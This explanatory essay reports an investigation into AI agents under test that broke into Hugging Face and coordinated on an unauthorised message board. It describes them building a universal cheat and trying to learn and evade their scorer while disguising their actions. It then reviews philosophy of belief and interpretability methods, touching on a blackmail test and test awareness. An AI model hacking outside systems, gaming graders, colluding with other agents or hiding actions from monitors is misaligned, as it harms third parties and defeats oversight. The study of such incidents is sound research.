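In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents exchanged on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

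Each agent had to complete a hacking exercise and submit a secret code to prove success. The exercise developers estimate that 30–40% of the exercises were impossible to solve in the intended way. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, although the impossible exercises might suggest that they did it to steal answers.

The best evidence for this is that the agents already had the answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents developed a universal cheat within four hours. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't obtained the code in the intended way. Finding out how the scorer worked might have solved that problem, but stealing a code wouldn't have.

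As far as METR knows, this belief was false, because OpenAI ran no such check and the agents could have passed by handing in their codes. This makes the incident an unusually good case for the intentional stance. The agents' belief in the check can explain why they spent days trying to get past it, which the actual scorer can't. It also explains why agents that had seen their code called themselves "poisoned", and why some warned newcomers not to look at theirs.

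The belief, together with a desire to pass, also helps explain which agents took risks. Some experiments would give the group useful information but would probably ruin the agent's own exercise. Agents that thought they were already poisoned sometimes volunteered, and one reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". Another agent abandoned its experiment after estimating that the experiment was more likely to hurt its own result than improve it. But a desire to pass can't be the whole explanation, since many agents also shared discoveries that did nothing for their own exercise and wrote that they wanted to help their peers.

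METR also counted the motives that agents expressed, which is weaker evidence. It used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents and an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89, so most expressed both. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR did not check these judgements carefully and thinks the two motives were often hard to tell apart. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

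Smith and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its decision. Here, the reasoning is somewhat better evidence than usual. The agents put a lot of effort into disguising their actions from the scorer but didn't seem to try to disguise their reasoning, so they probably weren't writing it to mislead the scorer.

The agents' reasoning also counts against the innocent explanation that they thought the attack was part of the exercise. METR examined samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended. It found no agent that concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. At least one agent called the activity malicious and decided not to take part.

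A simpler explanation is that agents join whatever project the others are working on. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90% soon joined the attack. METR notes that agents often took on a role without thinking much about whether it would help with their own exercise, and one researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. For most participants, this rule predicts joining the attack about as well as an interest in the scorer does.

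But the rule can't explain why the first agents turned to Hugging Face, or why one important coordinator seemed to lose interest after other agents found no connection between Hugging Face and the exercises. That coordinator's run ended soon afterwards, though, so it may have run out of time. The motive METR ascribed is therefore better supported for the agents that started and directed the project than for the hundreds that followed them.

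METR couldn't test the explanation on the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down. If OpenAI ran that model again in a sealed copy of the same environment, it could truthfully tell some agents that the scorer checks only the code. If the original agents attacked because of their belief about the scorer, these agents should hand in the code and stop. If they look for a way into Hugging Face anyway, they must have some other reason.

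## Could looking inside a model settle what it believes?

METR's investigators worked out what the Hugging Face agents believed from what the agents wrote and did. Suppose they had also had every weight in the model and every number it computed during the attack. That might settle whether an agent wanted to understand the scorer or to steal answers, if its real motive is somewhere in those numbers. Long before anyone could inspect a language model, philosophers were arguing about whether a person's real motive must be somewhere inside them.

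### Interpreting someone from scratch

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language without a dictionary or interpreter, by observing what people say and when they say it. Someone says "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might mean "attached rabbit parts", since these are present whenever a rabbit is. Asking whether this is the *same* gavagai as before would help only if the linguist already knew the word for "same", and an unusual translation of that word can keep the unusual translation of "gavagai" consistent with the answers. Quine concluded that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them correct.

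Donald Davidson's "Radical Interpretation" (1973) asked how an interpreter could work out a speaker's beliefs and meanings together. The main evidence is which sentences the speaker accepts as true, and in what circumstances. Suppose a woman accepts a certain sentence whenever it rains. The sentence might mean that it is raining, in which case she is right, or that the sun is shining, in which case she is wrong every time. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, which requires interpreters to treat speakers as mostly right and consistent by the interpreters' own standards. He thought this was unavoidable, because a speaker interpreted as wrong about nearly everything wouldn't be recognisable as having beliefs.

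*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) places both programmes and Dennett's intentional stance in a broadly behaviourist tradition. Davidson's interpreter may use only behaviour as evidence, not what happens inside the speaker's head.

In his 1974 reply to Davidson, David Lewis allowed the interpreter more evidence than Davidson had. Lewis's interpreter tries to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means from all the facts about Karl as a physical system, including his brain. Nobody could do this with a real person, but Chalmers points out that it is close to practical for a neural network, because researchers can record nearly everything it computes. Chalmers would also include the network's training history and, to allow for externalism, relevant facts about its environment.

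Lewis's interpreter still needs principles that connect physical facts to beliefs, and nobody has a complete set. Chalmers notes that most theories rely on the information a state carries, how the system uses it, or both. Theories based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Theories based on use handle those concepts better but often leave several interpretations open. He thinks partial theories, limited to certain systems or attitudes, are a realistic goal.

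### A list of concepts is not a belief

If a monitor detects that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a model, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", as Chalmers points out. Even if the monitor identified the complete proposition, it would still have to identify the model's attitude towards it, such as belief, desire or mere supposition.

Chalmers therefore proposes *thought logging* as a long-term goal. A thought logger would take the computational facts about a system and list its attitudes over time. For the invoice model, it might record the goal of making the test pass, then 20% confidence that the expected total is a typo, then the goal of changing that total. Ideally, it would also record which attitudes led to which others and the mechanisms that produced them.

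A complete log of beliefs is impossible if anyone who believes one thing is also disposed to accept endless consequences of it, such as "Paris is in France or pigs can fly". Chalmers suggests logging only the judgements that are active at a given time, or letting people search for the attitudes they care about. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, he also allows attitudes in a weaker sense, in which even a thermostat has a goal.

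He finds that present methods fall short in different ways. *Causal tracing* is a method for finding where a network stores a fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues gave a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", scrambled the activity for the tower's name, and restored the original activity piece by piece to see what brought back the answer "Paris". They then edited the part that brought it back so that the model put the tower in Rome. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see it. But it didn't continue "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", although we would expect that of someone who believed the tower was there.

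Probes can identify whole propositions, such as that a black piece is on a certain Othello square, but researchers usually have to choose each proposition in advance and know when it is true. Jiahai Feng and colleagues made the approach more flexible by using separate probes to find names and countries in a model's activity and another to detect which belong together. They could then assemble propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". The method still covers only a few kinds of fact and doesn't extend in any obvious way to goals.

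Sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to choose propositions in advance, but they mostly find concepts rather than propositions, and it can be unclear whether they find even concepts. A feature that is active when a model flatters someone may reflect a habit of flattering, not the concept of flattery, since people can flatter without thinking about flattery. A model's written reasoning comes in full sentences and can state goals and probabilities, but it is often inaccurate and incomplete.

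### Would an inner sentence settle it?

Dennett doubted that even a sentence inside the head would necessarily settle what someone meant. If brains contain sentences in an inner language, which philosophers call Mentalese, someone who finds the relevant sentence still has to interpret it, and can ask again who has the authority to say what it means.

He conceded that inner evidence sometimes helps. In his example, a man called Paul scribbles "GRAND LEGS—SEIZE OURS!" just before falling into a coma. A brain scan shows that he was trying to write French, in which the words mean roughly "large legacy, sixteen bears". His rich uncle had left him sixteen dancing bears instead of a fortune.

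But Dennett also described umpiring at first base in a baseball game. On a very close play, he jerked his thumb up, the signal for "out", while shouting "safe". When people asked which he had meant, he couldn't tell. He decided that the shout should count because he was better at speaking than at hand signals, but anyone else could have reached the same conclusion. A brain scan might have found both contradictory intentions, each in the appropriate place.

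This is a good argument against inferring a belief from the *form* of an inner state. But an inner state also has causes and effects, and these can rule out interpretations that its form leaves open. Suppose researchers find a state in the invoice model that they read as "the expected total is a typo", and suppress it before the model opens the test file. If the model goes back to repairing the program, the state helped cause the test edit, as a belief would. If the model edits the test anyway and only its report changes, the state probably helped produce an excuse.

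Knowing the causes might also have helped us decide what the umpire meant. If his view of the play led him to shout "safe" and his thumb went up out of habit, it would be reasonable to say that he meant "safe". But if his view of the play produced both intentions equally, a complete causal history would explain the shout and the thumb without giving us a reason to treat either as what he really meant, and we would have learned by looking inside that the question had no answer.

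A state's causal role can fit more than one interpretation. If a state has the right causes and effects to be about rabbits, it also has the right ones to be about attached rabbit parts, as long as the interpreter adjusts the readings of other states, such as the one for "same". The two interpretations predict the same result for every intervention, so the choice between them doesn't matter for predicting what the system will do. Some theories of content may still give reasons to prefer one.

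### What a belief-like state would have to do

Several researchers have trained probes to tell from a model's activity whether a statement is true, hoping to learn what the model believes. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested two such methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and found that both failed to generalise in basic ways. For example, probes trained on plain statements could fail on negated ones.

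Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four conditions for treating an internal state as a belief, which a state can meet to different degrees. *Accuracy* requires the state to be right about questions the model should be able to answer. *Coherence* requires it to be consistent, so that it doesn't mark both a statement and its negation as true. *Uniformity* requires it to work the same way across subjects, such as geography and medicine. *Use* requires it to guide what the model does.

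*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports the view that earlier probes failed because their designers aimed at only one condition. A probe trained only for accuracy may pick up something that merely correlates with truth in its training examples, such as how often people write a true sentence like "Paris is the capital of France."

Coherence alone is too weak for a different reason. If a probe gives a true statement a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.1, the two add up to 1, as they should. But the probabilities also add up to 1 for a probe that gets everything backwards, giving 0.1 and 0.9, and for a probe that tracks what most people think.

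Recent results on coherence are mixed. Bayes' theorem states how much new evidence should change someone's confidence in a claim. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models followed it more closely. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence in models' internal representations. It suggests using the formal theory to measure how coherent a model is, without requiring perfect coherence. That seems fair, since people also break the rules of probability and still have beliefs.

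*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines whether models act as their beliefs imply when they screen patients for kidney disease, play the hidden-role game Werewolf, or forecast the results of social science experiments. It concludes that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting how highly capable models behave in such settings. Asking a model for a probability was a relatively good way to measure its belief, so researchers may often not need to look inside. They need to most when they suspect that a model is hiding something, because they then have less reason to trust its answer.

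### The words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic described a method that needs neither labelled examples nor a list of propositions. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words a model's internal activity tends to make it say, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate

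$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activity in that layer at token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's activity at the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how a small change in the first would change the second. They average this over many tokens in 1,000 texts, so that the result reflects what the activity generally disposes the model to say. Multiplying a new pattern of activity by $J_\ell$ then gives an estimate of its effect on the last layer, which the model's own final step converts into a score for every word in its vocabulary.

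For the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens found "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

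The "ant" direction might have worked only because it already contained some "6". The researchers checked this by also swapping the answers directly. They had to swap the middle step earlier in the network than the answers for the swap to take effect, which suggests that the model used "spider" to work out the answer.

They also used another method to find the representation of each middle step, then split it into the part the lens could express and the rest. The lens's part made up only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it redirected the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest redirected it in 28%, and in only 6% when they held the lens's part at its original values. This is good evidence that the model uses what the lens finds.

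One of their experiments produced something much like Dennett's umpire. They gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect an inserted French sentence.

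The altered state only partly met Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition for a belief that the passage was in French, since it guided some but not all of what a belief about the language should guide. The swap also left intact information about the language that the model's activity carried in another form. The experiment explains both the answer and the continuation but, as with the umpire, doesn't single out either as the model's real belief. Chalmers mentions that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls similar human cases "in-between believing". The swap caused the conflict between the answer and the continuation, though, and the model's answers and writing agreed without it.

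The lens also has limits that matter for thought logging. It names only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" (a hidden instruction in a text) appears as two separate words. Some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it produces a "bag of concepts". A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model has combined them, so the lens leaves Chalmers's problem with *kill* and *humans* unsolved. Practised tasks can bypass the activity the lens reads, so Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all of a model's plans would show up there.

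### Turning activity into sentences

Another group at Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), tried to describe a model's activity in whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they trained two modified copies of a model. One turns a pattern of activity $h$ into a short description, and the other uses only that description to produce an approximation of the activity, $\hat{h}$. Training minimizes the error $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activity captured about 60–80% of the variation in the original.

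These descriptions can be useful. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 used a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it had already worked out, and an attribution graph supported this.

But the descriptions contain many false details. One, for a text about Korean historical records, named a source that the text didn't mention. The rate of false claims about the texts stayed roughly the same during training, even as the rebuilt activity became more accurate. The researchers therefore advise reading the descriptions for general themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across several tokens.

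Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this weakness comes from the training goal. Suppose a description says that an internal state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the list of words is enough to rebuild the activity, the claim about softening bad news could be false without making the score worse. A description can identify an internal state without explaining what it does, just as "the Lone Star State" identifies Texas without explaining what Texas does. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also distinguishes successful reconstruction from the faithfulness of individual claims, and argues that in practice one can occur without the other.

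This objection is strong against treating a good reconstruction as proof that the description is true, but weaker when researchers use the description to predict the effect of an intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number. They then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, converted both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's activity. The model gave odd numbers much more often. Since the edit didn't mention odd numbers, the researchers take this as evidence that they had changed a belief about the reward.

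Šekrst and Geld reply that the state might instead represent the instructions or be a tendency towards certain outputs. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, but others could. Researchers could ask the altered model to advise a player who wants to *lose* points. If it believes that even numbers are penalised, it should recommend an even number, whereas a tendency to produce odd numbers should favour an odd one. They could also give the model good evidence that the instructions are out of date. This should change a belief about the reward but not a representation of the instructions.

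Other researchers are trying to make the descriptions more trustworthy. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) first reconstruct the source text from the model's activity, then have a separate model answer questions about the reconstructed text. People can read this text to see what the answers depend on, which should make invented details easier to catch. But it doesn't show whether the model believes what it has read.

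A describer might also just paraphrase nearby text instead of describing the activity. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a useful set-up for checking this. It gives the same user message to versions of a model trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. If a description of the activity during that message names the right secret word, the word can't have come from the message.

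The descriptions are hardest to check when they concern beliefs that a model never expresses. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It didn't, and it never suggested in its written reasoning that the situation was a test, but according to the descriptions, the scenario seemed constructed to manipulate it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that nobody can directly observe whether the model believed this, so they checked instead that such descriptions were more common in tests than in real use, and less common when they made the tests more realistic.

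Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing only how artificial a prompt looks would pass the same checks. A small detail in the results supports their caution. Among 50 real coding sessions, the method flagged two as showing awareness of being tested, and both were conversations about designing tests. The model was presumably representing the *concept* of a test without believing it was in one.

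A better check would separate how artificial a request looks from the evidence that it is a test. Researchers could give the model an artificial-looking request with good evidence that it is real, and a realistic one with good evidence that it is a test. The internal state should be stronger for the first request if it represents artificiality, and stronger for the second if it represents a belief about being tested.
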